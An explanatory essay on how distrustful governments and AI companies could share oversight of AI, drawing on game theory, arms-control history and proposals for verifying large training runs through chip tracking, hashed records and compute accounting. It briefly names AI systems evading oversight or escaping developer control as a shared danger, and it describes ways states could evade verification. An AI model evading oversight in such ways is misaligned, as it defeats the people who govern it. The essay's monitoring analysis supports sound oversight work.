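# Getting parties that distrust each other to share oversight of AI

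## What shared oversight of AI is, and why distrust blocks it

Shared oversight of AI is an arrangement in which governments or companies let one another, or a body they all accept, see, test or limit some of their AI work. The parties are usually competitors that share some dangers. Wagman (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that neither Washington nor Beijing gains if it loses control of AI systems that can replicate on their own, speed up the development of their successors or evade oversight, or if AI enables a biological or cyber catastrophe. But each party suspects that the others will cheat, spy or withdraw, so it may refuse an arrangement that would leave everyone better off.

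Overseeing AI mostly means overseeing how models are made. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are produced by a training run rather than written by hand. During the run, many specialised chips spend weeks or months processing enormous quantities of text, images or other data, while an algorithm adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model performs well. Compute means the chips and the processing they do, both in training and when people use the finished model. An overseer can examine the chips, the training run, the finished model, or how the developer guards and deploys it.

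### From a hotline to a monitored training run

Arrangements differ greatly in how much they require of each party. An incident hotline requires the least, because each party only agrees to tell the others when something has gone badly wrong, such as a system escaping its developer's control. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel of this kind, according to the government statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

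Joint testing goes further, with experts from both sides examining a model together, or running the same tests separately and comparing results, to look for abilities such as helping to design a weapon. Each side then learns something about what the other's models can do and how the other tests them. The parties can also start by exchanging testing methods without sharing their models. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted talks with China to cover best practices for testing advanced models, though he warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

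In an outside audit, a party lets an independent examiner check its records, models and security against an agreed standard and tell the other parties whether it passed. A more intrusive form of audit uses an embedded evaluator, who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and staff.

Declaring and monitoring training runs is the most demanding form of shared oversight. A party announces a large run before it begins, giving its location, purpose and planned compute, and the others check that the run matches the announcement and stays within any agreed limit. They also need some way to tell that no undeclared run is happening elsewhere, which is much harder. This arrangement could stop a dangerous model from being built, whereas a hotline only lets parties share the news afterwards. However, it also requires each party to reveal far more to its rivals.

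### Governments and companies

The two relationships that matter most are the one between the United States and China and the one among the few companies that build the most capable models. Trust between the two governments is low because each fears that the other will turn a lead in AI into a strategic advantage. Even so, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the start of a formal dialogue in September. The two presidents held hands and briefly hugged when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but big disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

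Trust is low among companies because one that slows down to make its product safer may fall behind one that does not. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that careful development takes time and money, and that the first company to market may win customers who find it costly to switch, along with scarce hardware, data and researchers. They concede that being first does not always bring an advantage, because latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where that matters more than being first, companies have less reason to skimp on safety.

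The two relationships differ because companies in the same country answer to courts and regulators that can in principle compel them to keep a bargain, while nobody can compel the United States or China to keep one. Each relationship also affects the other. Wagman points out that if American companies slowed down together while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the United States could lose its strategic advantage, and China would face the same problem if the roles were reversed.

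### Trust and assurance

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean either a good opinion of someone or a settled expectation of what they will do. It helps to separate the two when discussing rivals. The political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust in 2005 as the belief that "the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation" (quoted in Wheeler 2008). *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) treats this belief as a probability, so that it can be used in calculations. A party with trust of 0.7 thinks there is a 70% chance that its counterpart is a benign type, which prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation, and a 30% chance that it is a hostile type, which has the opposite preference. These labels describe preferences in one particular dealing, so a government with an aggressive record elsewhere still counts as benign if it would rather see both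 sides restrained than gain an edge by cheating.

Assurance is confidence that the other party will comply because its incentives or constraints make it comply, whatever its motives. A lender who holds the deeds to a borrower's house has assurance, even if they don't trust the borrower at all. The contrast between trust and assurance comes from social psychology. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) defines trust as a bias in how people judge a partner about whom they have incomplete information, which is closer to a disposition than to Kydd's probability. It defines assurance as the perception that incentives lead the partner to cooperate, which is the sense that matters for rivals.

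Wagman argues that the first workable AI pact should suit a world without trust by relying on assurance. It should make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that complying becomes the rational choice. But detection requires access, which parties that distrust each other are reluctant to grant. They may therefore need some trust before such a pact can start to work.

### Three obstacles

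Parties may refuse to cooperate for three different reasons. Their interests may conflict, so that at least one of them would rather exploit the other than cooperate. Their interests may be compatible, but neither can be sure of the other's motives. Or they may have a fair idea of each other's motives but be unable to see what the other is doing. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) call uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities "mistrust" and imperfect observation of its actions "misperception." Identifying the obstacle matters because goodwill gestures won't sway a party that is set on winning at the other's expense, and two parties that already want restraint may not need heavy penalties.

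The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a real conflict of interest in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Here, "cooperate" means opening the agreed part of one's AI work and keeping to the agreed limits, and "defect" means refusing the agreement, or signing it and then cheating. The table gives the payoffs for two hostile types, with A's first in each cell. The numbers come from Yoder and Haynes, and only their relative sizes matter.

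| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. A therefore defects whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both get 0 when they could have had 1 each. Better information does not help, since A would defect even if it were certain that B would cooperate. Changing the payoffs can help. Suppose a party caught defecting loses 3, and inspectors catch half of all defections. The expected penalty is then 1.5. If B cooperates, A now gets an average of 0.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets an average of −1.5 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Even a hostile type then does better by cooperating, provided somebody can impose the penalty.

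Two benign types play a different game, the stag hunt. Acemoglu and Wolitzky trace it to Rousseau, who described two hunters in 1755. They can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either hunter alone can catch a hare, which is worth less.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here each party does best by doing what the other does. If the other cooperates, a party gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The parties can still end up with 0 each, because a party that expects the other to defect will defect too.

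Researchers disagree about which of the two games describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their survival first. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it, and rushing makes that more likely. Even if it stayed under control, it would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home. A state that weighs these risks should prefer mutual restraint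 to racing, and should race only if it believes that others will.

The paper's argument is explicitly conditional and depends on how serious a government thinks those dangers are. A government that thinks it can win the race safely would rather exploit its rival's restraint than match it, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. The argument is also weaker for ordinary commercial and military AI, where a lead may bring steady gains without provoking a war.

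### How much trust is enough

A party usually does not know which game it is in, because it does not know the other's type. Let p be its trust, the probability that the other is benign. Suppose it is benign itself, and expects benign others to cooperate and hostile ones to defect. If it cooperates, it gets 2 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

If it defects, it gets 1 from a benign counterpart and 0 from a hostile one, so its expected payoff is p. It therefore cooperates only when 3p − 1 ≥ p, or p ≥ 1/2.

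Acemoglu and Wolitzky's analysis adds two complications. First, both parties need enough trust. Suppose everyone knows that A is benign, but A thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that B is. A will defect, and B will foresee this and defect too, even if B is benign. Second, even if both parties have enough trust, they might not cooperate, because each might defect if it expects the other to.

The figure of one half depends on the payoffs. A benign party needs trust of L / (L + G), where L is what it loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, and G is what it gains by returning cooperation instead of exploiting it. Both are 1 in the stag hunt table, which gives one half. If a party expected to lose 9 instead of 1 from a rival's secret breakthrough, it would need trust of 0.9. Two governments that sincerely want restraint could then both refuse it, even if each thought the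 other was probably sincere.

In international relations theory, offensive realists hold that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and so must assume the worst, which amounts to setting p at zero. According to Yoder and Haynes, critics answer that gambling on cooperation is often less risky than a move that guarantees hostility, and that benign states can reveal themselves by taking steps that hostile states would lose too much by taking. Kydd models this process in two rounds, with low stakes first. By the arithmetic above, treating a probable friend as an enemy makes sense only when the loss from misplaced trust is very large compared with the gain from cooperation. Many people expect the loss to be that large with advanced AI, so the size of L matters as much as anyone's sincerity.

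Askell and colleagues reached a similar list of conditions from the side of business. They name five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and each has its place in the calculation:

| Factor | What it changes |
|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p |
| Large shared gains from cooperation | Raises the 2 for mutual cooperation |
| Low exposure if others do not reciprocate | Brings the −1 closer to zero |
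| Small advantage from exploiting others | Lowers the 1 for exploiting |
| Large shared losses if everyone defects | Lowers the 0 for mutual defection |

The last four reduce the trust a benign party needs. The last does so because the worse an unrestrained race looks to everyone, the less a party risks by trying cooperation.

### When actions are hard to see

So far both parties have moved at once. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a version in which A moves first and B sees A's move before choosing its own. With the stag hunt payoffs, and a benign B that copies A's move, A can expect at most 0 from defecting, because B will defect in return. A then cooperates whenever 3p − 1 is at least 0, so trust of one third is enough. B's ability to see and respond to A's move lowers the trust A needs, without changing either party's motives.

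Mistakes push the required trust back up. If there is one chance in ten that B takes A's cooperation for defection, A needs trust of about 0.37. At one chance in three, A needs trust of one half again, so moving in turn no longer helps. Such misreadings are fairly common between the United States and China. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, most Americans regarded House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as consistent with the status quo, while China regarded it as a significant escalation. In AI, a new data centre might serve ordinary customers or a secret training run, and the two can look alike from outside. A party may also not know what its rival has perceived, and so be unable to correct the error, a problem Acemoglu and Wolitzky call misunderstanding.

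Every mechanism for drawing distrustful parties into shared oversight raises p, changes the payoffs or makes actions visible, and some do more than one. A small concession raises p if it involves a sacrifice that a hostile party would not have made. Penalties for cheating and benefits reserved for members change the payoffs. Inspections, outside evaluators and chip monitoring make actions visible, and a warning channel helps to clear up misunderstandings after one side has misread the other's actions.

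These routes can also compensate for one another, because a benign party needs only a sufficient chance that the other will cooperate, for whatever reason. If both sides move at once and a benign party puts p at 0.2, it will still cooperate if it believes that inspections and penalties have a 37.5% chance of making a hostile counterpart cooperate. The overall chance of cooperation is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, which is enough in this case. Verification can therefore work even when it is far from perfect, though how reliable it must be depends on how much harm an undetected breach would do.

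## How much a rival must see, and how much it is safe to show

Inspections can provide assurance only if the inspected party lets the inspectors in, and governments have often refused. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why. Military spending came to $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2% of world output, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to arm less. A state could give inspectors enough access for its rival to see any cheating at once and respond. If both sides did this, neither would need to trust the other. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements, that each side fears secret cheating, therefore leaves open why states don't allow such access.

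The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that access which proves compliance may also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

### The game, move by move

Their model has two states. A does the monitoring, and B may arm. (They report similar results when both can do both.) Each period runs as follows:

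1. A either acts against B or offers it a share of whatever they are disputing. Acting can mean war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up, and it ends the game at a cost to both.
2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to spend money on new arms. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, and success becomes public at once, because B wants to bargain with its new strength.
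4. If the attempt fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to do so if B is open. There are no false alarms.

Opening up can also weaken B and strengthen A in a conflict, because A learns things unrelated to the agreement. Without a deal, B therefore stays closed. In the appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman point out that B does this to protect its prospects in a conflict, not to hide its arming, since both sides already know that B will arm if there is no deal. A state with no banned weapons could have the same reason to refuse inspectors.

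In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would without a deal, which may mean conflict.

### How good the monitoring has to be

Suppose first that B stays closed, so that A must rely on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
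|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period counts compared with this one | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| S | Surplus: what the two sides together save by keeping the deal | 2 |
| k | Cost to B of one period of arming | 0.05 |
| W | B's expected value from conflict once it has the new arms | W − V = 5 |
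| V | B's expected value if A catches it and the deal collapses | |

The right side of the inequality is B's temptation, which is the discounted chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. Here it is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.425. The left side is what B puts at risk. A can offer B at most the surplus S for complying, and B loses it if the arming succeeds and becomes public, or if the arming fails and A detects it. With these values the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ must be at least 0.235 / 1.71, or about 0.14.

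A 14% chance of detection may seem very low. A B that kept trying would have about a 45% chance of getting its new weapon before A caught it. The deal holds anyway, because for B the prize is not worth the risk. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and it moves a good deal when the other values change:

| Change to the example | Detection chance required |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
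| Arming costs twice as much | 0.11 |
| Each attempt is twice as likely to succeed | 0.34 |
| The surplus from the deal is half as large | 0.39 |
| The gain from successful arming is twice as large | 0.42 |

If A's own intelligence doesn't provide enough monitoring to support a deal, B can make up the difference by opening itself to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections didn't affect either side's prospects in a conflict, some level of monitoring short of perfect would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

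When access does strengthen A, a deal must also meet a security requirement. What A learns must not make it so strong that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the bargain. In symbols, with X for A's value from conflict while B is open, and V for B's value when the deal has ended and B is closed,

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

The right side is the total value the two parties can ever divide, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left side adds up what each could get by leaving the deal, A by exploiting what it has seen and B by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly. If that total exceeds 20, no division of the benefits can keep both parties in the deal.

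In the same example, suppose a conflict with a closed B is worth 16 to A and 2 to B, destroying 2 of the 20, and W is 7. The inequality then requires X to be at most 17.55, so access can add at most 1.55 to A's strength. Suppose also that A's own intelligence would detect only 5% of attempts. If every further 10 percentage points of detection adds 0.5 to A's value from conflict and takes 0.5 from B's, the security requirement allows detection of up to 36%. The minimum detection rate rises from 14% to 17%, because a stronger A has to keep more for itself and can offer B less. Any level of access that gives a detection rate between 17% and 36% will work. But if every 10 points adds 2 to A's value and takes 2 from B's, the security requirement caps detection at about 13%. No level of access is then both revealing enough for A and safe enough for B, even though both would gain from the limit.

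### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three historical rivalries, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could not get this from its own intelligence, because Iraq had already concealed much of its nuclear programme and went on concealing most of its biological one for years. International inspectors could have found out, but the sites they most needed to see were also the ones Saddam Hussein relied on for his safety. The palaces where he lived were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow, and the CIA, which had penetrated the inspection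 teams, reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved a site tied to his security. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

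Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections, and there would have been no war. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so the inspections would have had to be permanent. The US government was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have been satisfied with disarming him.

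Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. The Washington and London naval treaties did not provide for inspections because nobody needed them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers reported on it. But a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, so limits on air power would have required inspectors. Such inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the Admiralty thought tolerable only if other countries did not know. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government short of AI chips could likewise keep inspectors out to hide its weakness.

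One such trade-off eased during the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that were carried on mobile launchers and could evade satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". American officials later decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, they asked for access to a single missile factory and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage but produced different neutron readings, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*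 (2026).

These cases are strong evidence that officials worried about the trade-off, because the officials recorded their worries. It is harder to show that they would have signed more agreements without those worries.

### Why some technologies are harder to limit

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares twenty-four military technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector might discover. The classification of some technologies changed as they developed.

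| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles from the technology itself | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right group the "dead zone". Satellites entered it in the 1970s. Spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses came to depend on space. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a ban without inspections, and that inspections might disclose too much. Civilian and military nuclear material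 are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But a country that opens its nuclear plants to inspectors reveals little else about its military. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The two studies disagree about why Washington and Moscow could not freeze their missile numbers in 1964 but did agree on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in where the missiles were kept. The superpowers had begun to place them in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, governments may be able to make an activity easier to verify by changing how they carry it out. They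 could, for example, keep very large training runs in buildings that do no military work, though they would give up some flexibility in how they use their chips.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because only the code can show whether a system is for military use, and the same technology will be used throughout armed forces and businesses. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, although a state could then respond only after the damage was done. NIPP, an American national security think tank, similarly objects to treating AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability built from compute, factories, talent and energy.

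This forecast for AI goes beyond the evidence from the twenty-four cases. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, and the means of production, because these are not themselves weapons. An agreement on training runs would regulate large installations full of chips. Outsiders can see those much more easily than they can tell what a piece of software is for, though the same installation may serve many users.

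### A duty to declare large training runs

In *Proving the Negative* (August 2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies these ideas to a hypothetical agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let each other monitor those runs. AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A technical body run jointly by the two governments would compare those records with lists of chips and other evidence, and would ask for access to a site if it found inconsistencies. Each side would have warning of what the other was building, but development would continue, with no cap on how capable the systems could be.

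Large training runs are promising to monitor because they need thousands of chips, a great deal of power and special cooling. But a cluster used for training might also serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, monitors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers would also reveal how fast the country could mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks were. Each government would have to weigh that exposure against the warning it gained.

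Daley accepts that better technology can let monitors learn more while intruding less, but argues that better analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data. A series of reports confirming only that runs were within the limit could reveal how often a laboratory experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this data with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and store everything until it had a better AI system to analyse it. A government that foresees this will restrict the data it provides. Its rival will then be less certain and inclined to demand more access, which will make the government more worried about spying.

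The model helps show when this spiral would stop a deal. For a given amount of access, better analysis makes an agreement easier by raising the chance of detection, but harder by raising what the monitoring side gains in a conflict. The net effect depends on which grows faster. Daley claims only that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, and has no measurements showing that it will. The balance might change if monitors could learn only whether a run complied. Lawfare has published a claim that cryptographic techniques would let the two countries verify an agreement without revealing their secrets. Daley doubts that anyone has shown this to work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

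His case also depends on what each side thinks a lead in AI is worth. Advance warning appeals to both only if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If one does, a country that is behind might welcome the agreement, but the leader would give up part of a decisive advantage. In the worked example, if B's gain from successful arming is 15 instead of 5, the required chance of detection rises from 14% to at least 69%. The amount that access may safely add to A's strength also falls from 1.55 to 0.55, because B has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and racing.

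Coe and Vaynman's model reaches a different result because it lets one state offer the other more of what they are disputing in return for its restraint. Even a decisive new weapon then does not prevent a deal, if opening up reveals nothing else of military use. It is hard to see what China or the United States could offer the other in exchange for what the other believed to be permanent superiority.

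### Is politics the real obstacle?

Many people who have worked on nuclear verification would put less weight on secrets and more on politics. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) accept that the available technology has limited nuclear verification, but argue that the main obstacles have been political, both within countries and between them. They expect the same to be true of AI.

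Coe and Vaynman had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They say domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe. Hawks in one country insist on intrusive inspections to deter cheating, and the other country refuses because they would expose it. If inspections were harmless, the other country would agree to them and the hawks would have no reason to object.

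The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban are a good case for comparing the two views. Scientists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. This looks like the failure the model describes, since the least Washington would accept was more than Moscow thought safe. But both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could live with, rather than seismologists' estimates, and the governments had other disagreements, including over how the inspections would work.

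Coe and Vaynman's reply also assumes that the hawks will be satisfied once inspections are good enough. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a test ban used the real technical problem that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy and treated any chance of it as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. An opponent who does not want an agreement can keep raising the standard, however safe and thorough the inspections become.

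The severity of the trade-off is itself partly a matter of judgment. The INF Treaty became possible partly because the Soviet leadership stopped believing its generals and decided that they were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country's strength. An agreement can also lapse even when the parties have worked out how to inspect each other. New START, the last treaty that obliged the United States and Russia to be open about their long-range nuclear forces, provided for inspections, but it expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

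It seems that a severe trade-off between transparency and security can prevent an agreement that both governments want, while a mild one does not guarantee that they will want it. This makes domestic politics especially important for AI. Under Daley's scheme, private laboratories and cloud companies would have to keep the records, so each government would need enough authority over its own industry to make them do it. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks, and should come first.

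### How much doubt to accept

Verification is adequate when the remaining doubt is small enough for a government to accept. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. But agreements vary greatly in how much verification they need. The British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small breaches of the naval treaties, because small breaches would not change the balance at sea. American negotiators signed the INF Treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of its reactors and enrichment plants but none of its military bases, where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that a deal covering the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept.

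How much doubt a government can accept depends on how much a rival could gain by cheating. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters less when both sides have many. The same reasoning favours Daley's agreement over a complete ban on large training runs. If both countries keep developing AI in the open, one undeclared run should give a smaller advantage than if the other country had stopped altogether.

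Negotiators would still have to decide the smallest undeclared training run they must be able to catch, how likely they must be to catch it, and how quickly. Speed matters because the run's owner may have finished the model and copied it by the time they discover the run. They would also have to decide how to count a run divided among several companies or countries. And they would have to revise the limit as developers learn to get the same capability from less training. Models can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more compute when they answer questions.

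Daley proposes that the two sides first agree on which kinds of cheating they want to catch. Independent teams would then test how well the monitoring system detects those kinds of cheating and publish how uncertain the results are. Critics could still reject the agreement, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time the parties came close to signing.

Tests of this kind can measure how often the monitors would catch a cheater, but not how much a government's rival would gain from a hidden training run. In the worked example, someone who puts that gain at 5 should accept monitoring that catches 14% of attempts, while someone who puts it at 15 should insist on at least 69%. Two officials could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to sign, because one expects a secret lead in AI to be temporary and the other expects it to be permanent.

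## Checking AI work without exposing secrets

Weapons scientists have looked for ways to let inspectors learn only whether a rival is complying. Suppose a country that has promised to dismantle some warheads presents one in a sealed container. The inspectors need to confirm that the warhead is real, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal its design. An information barrier is a sealed computer placed between the radiation detector and the inspectors. It compares the measurement with an agreed rule, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or with an earlier recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. It then shows a green or red light and deletes the measurement. Several governments have built prototypes, but no arms treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that warheads are real.

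An information barrier for AI would let a developer prove that it trained a model as declared without showing its rivals the weights, data or code. Suppose a developer declares a training run on 20,000 chips for 100 days. The inspectors, who work for a rival government or a joint body, want to confirm the declaration and make sure that the same chips are not also training something else. The work has five steps:

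| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Secret at risk | Who must trust what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count and locate the chips | Inventories, site visits, signals from chips | A list of chips and places | Total compute, and what else is on the site | Inspectors: cameras and the chips' identity keys |
| Record the work | Code, data and snapshots of the weights | A short fingerprint of each file | The files, if anyone copies them | Inspectors: the device that makes the fingerprints |
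| Check that the record is complete | Power use, network traffic, hours worked | Any unexplained activity | How and when the developer uses its chips | Inspectors: the sensors. Developer: that the sensors send out nothing extra |
| Test the record against the declaration | A random sample of the files | Match or mismatch | Weights, data and code | Both: the computer that repeats the work |
| Release the answer | The test results | Yes, no or a request for more access | Anything hidden in the answer | Both: the device that controls what leaves |

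### Counting and locating the chips

The developer first hands over a list of its chips and their locations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) models such a list on the inventories of nuclear material that countries send to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Krawec doubts such a list could come soon, because no international body has the power to demand it from AI companies.

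Inspectors then visit the data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to show that no chips leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise inspectors to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and many small sites could train a large model together. Visits could begin almost immediately with current technology, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language *Summary* of the report.

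Chips could also report their locations. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. The chip signs each reply with a secret key so that another machine can't reply in its place. This reveals less than a visit, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a well-equipped state might extract the key from one of today's chips and use it to fake the chip's location.

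Neither method finds a chip that was never on the list, so governments also have to compare the list with their own evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several sources that need no permission from the suspected country, including infrared satellite images of waste heat, electricity use, customs data and records of large payments. A country could weaken each source by disguising its buildings or purchases. If customs data suggest that a country imported 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 97,000, the missing 3,000 may matter more than any error in the developer's records.

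### Recording the work

During the run, the developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used between snapshots. It keeps these files and gives the inspectors only a hash of each one, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, but changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. If the developer later swaps a file, the inspectors will therefore notice when they ask for it.

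Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system of this kind to help scientists trust one another's published results. At every update, their software records a fingerprint of the weights before and after, plus a hash of the data. It signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed. It also repeats a random selection of updates to check that they followed the declared method. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

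This overhead is low, although leading models are far larger. The bigger problem for rival governments is that the fast version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but an intelligence agency would have much more time and skill to attack the program.

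### Checking that nothing is missing

A developer could keep truthful records of one run and say nothing about another. Compute accounting is meant to rule this out by adding up the work the chips could have done. For example, 20,000 chips working for 2,400 hours provide 48 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm declared work that used 45 million, the remaining 3 million are not enough for a forbidden run that would need at least 5 million.

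This argument fails if the developer exaggerates how long the declared work took and uses the spare time for something else. Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how long the work should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such estimates among the unsolved research problems.

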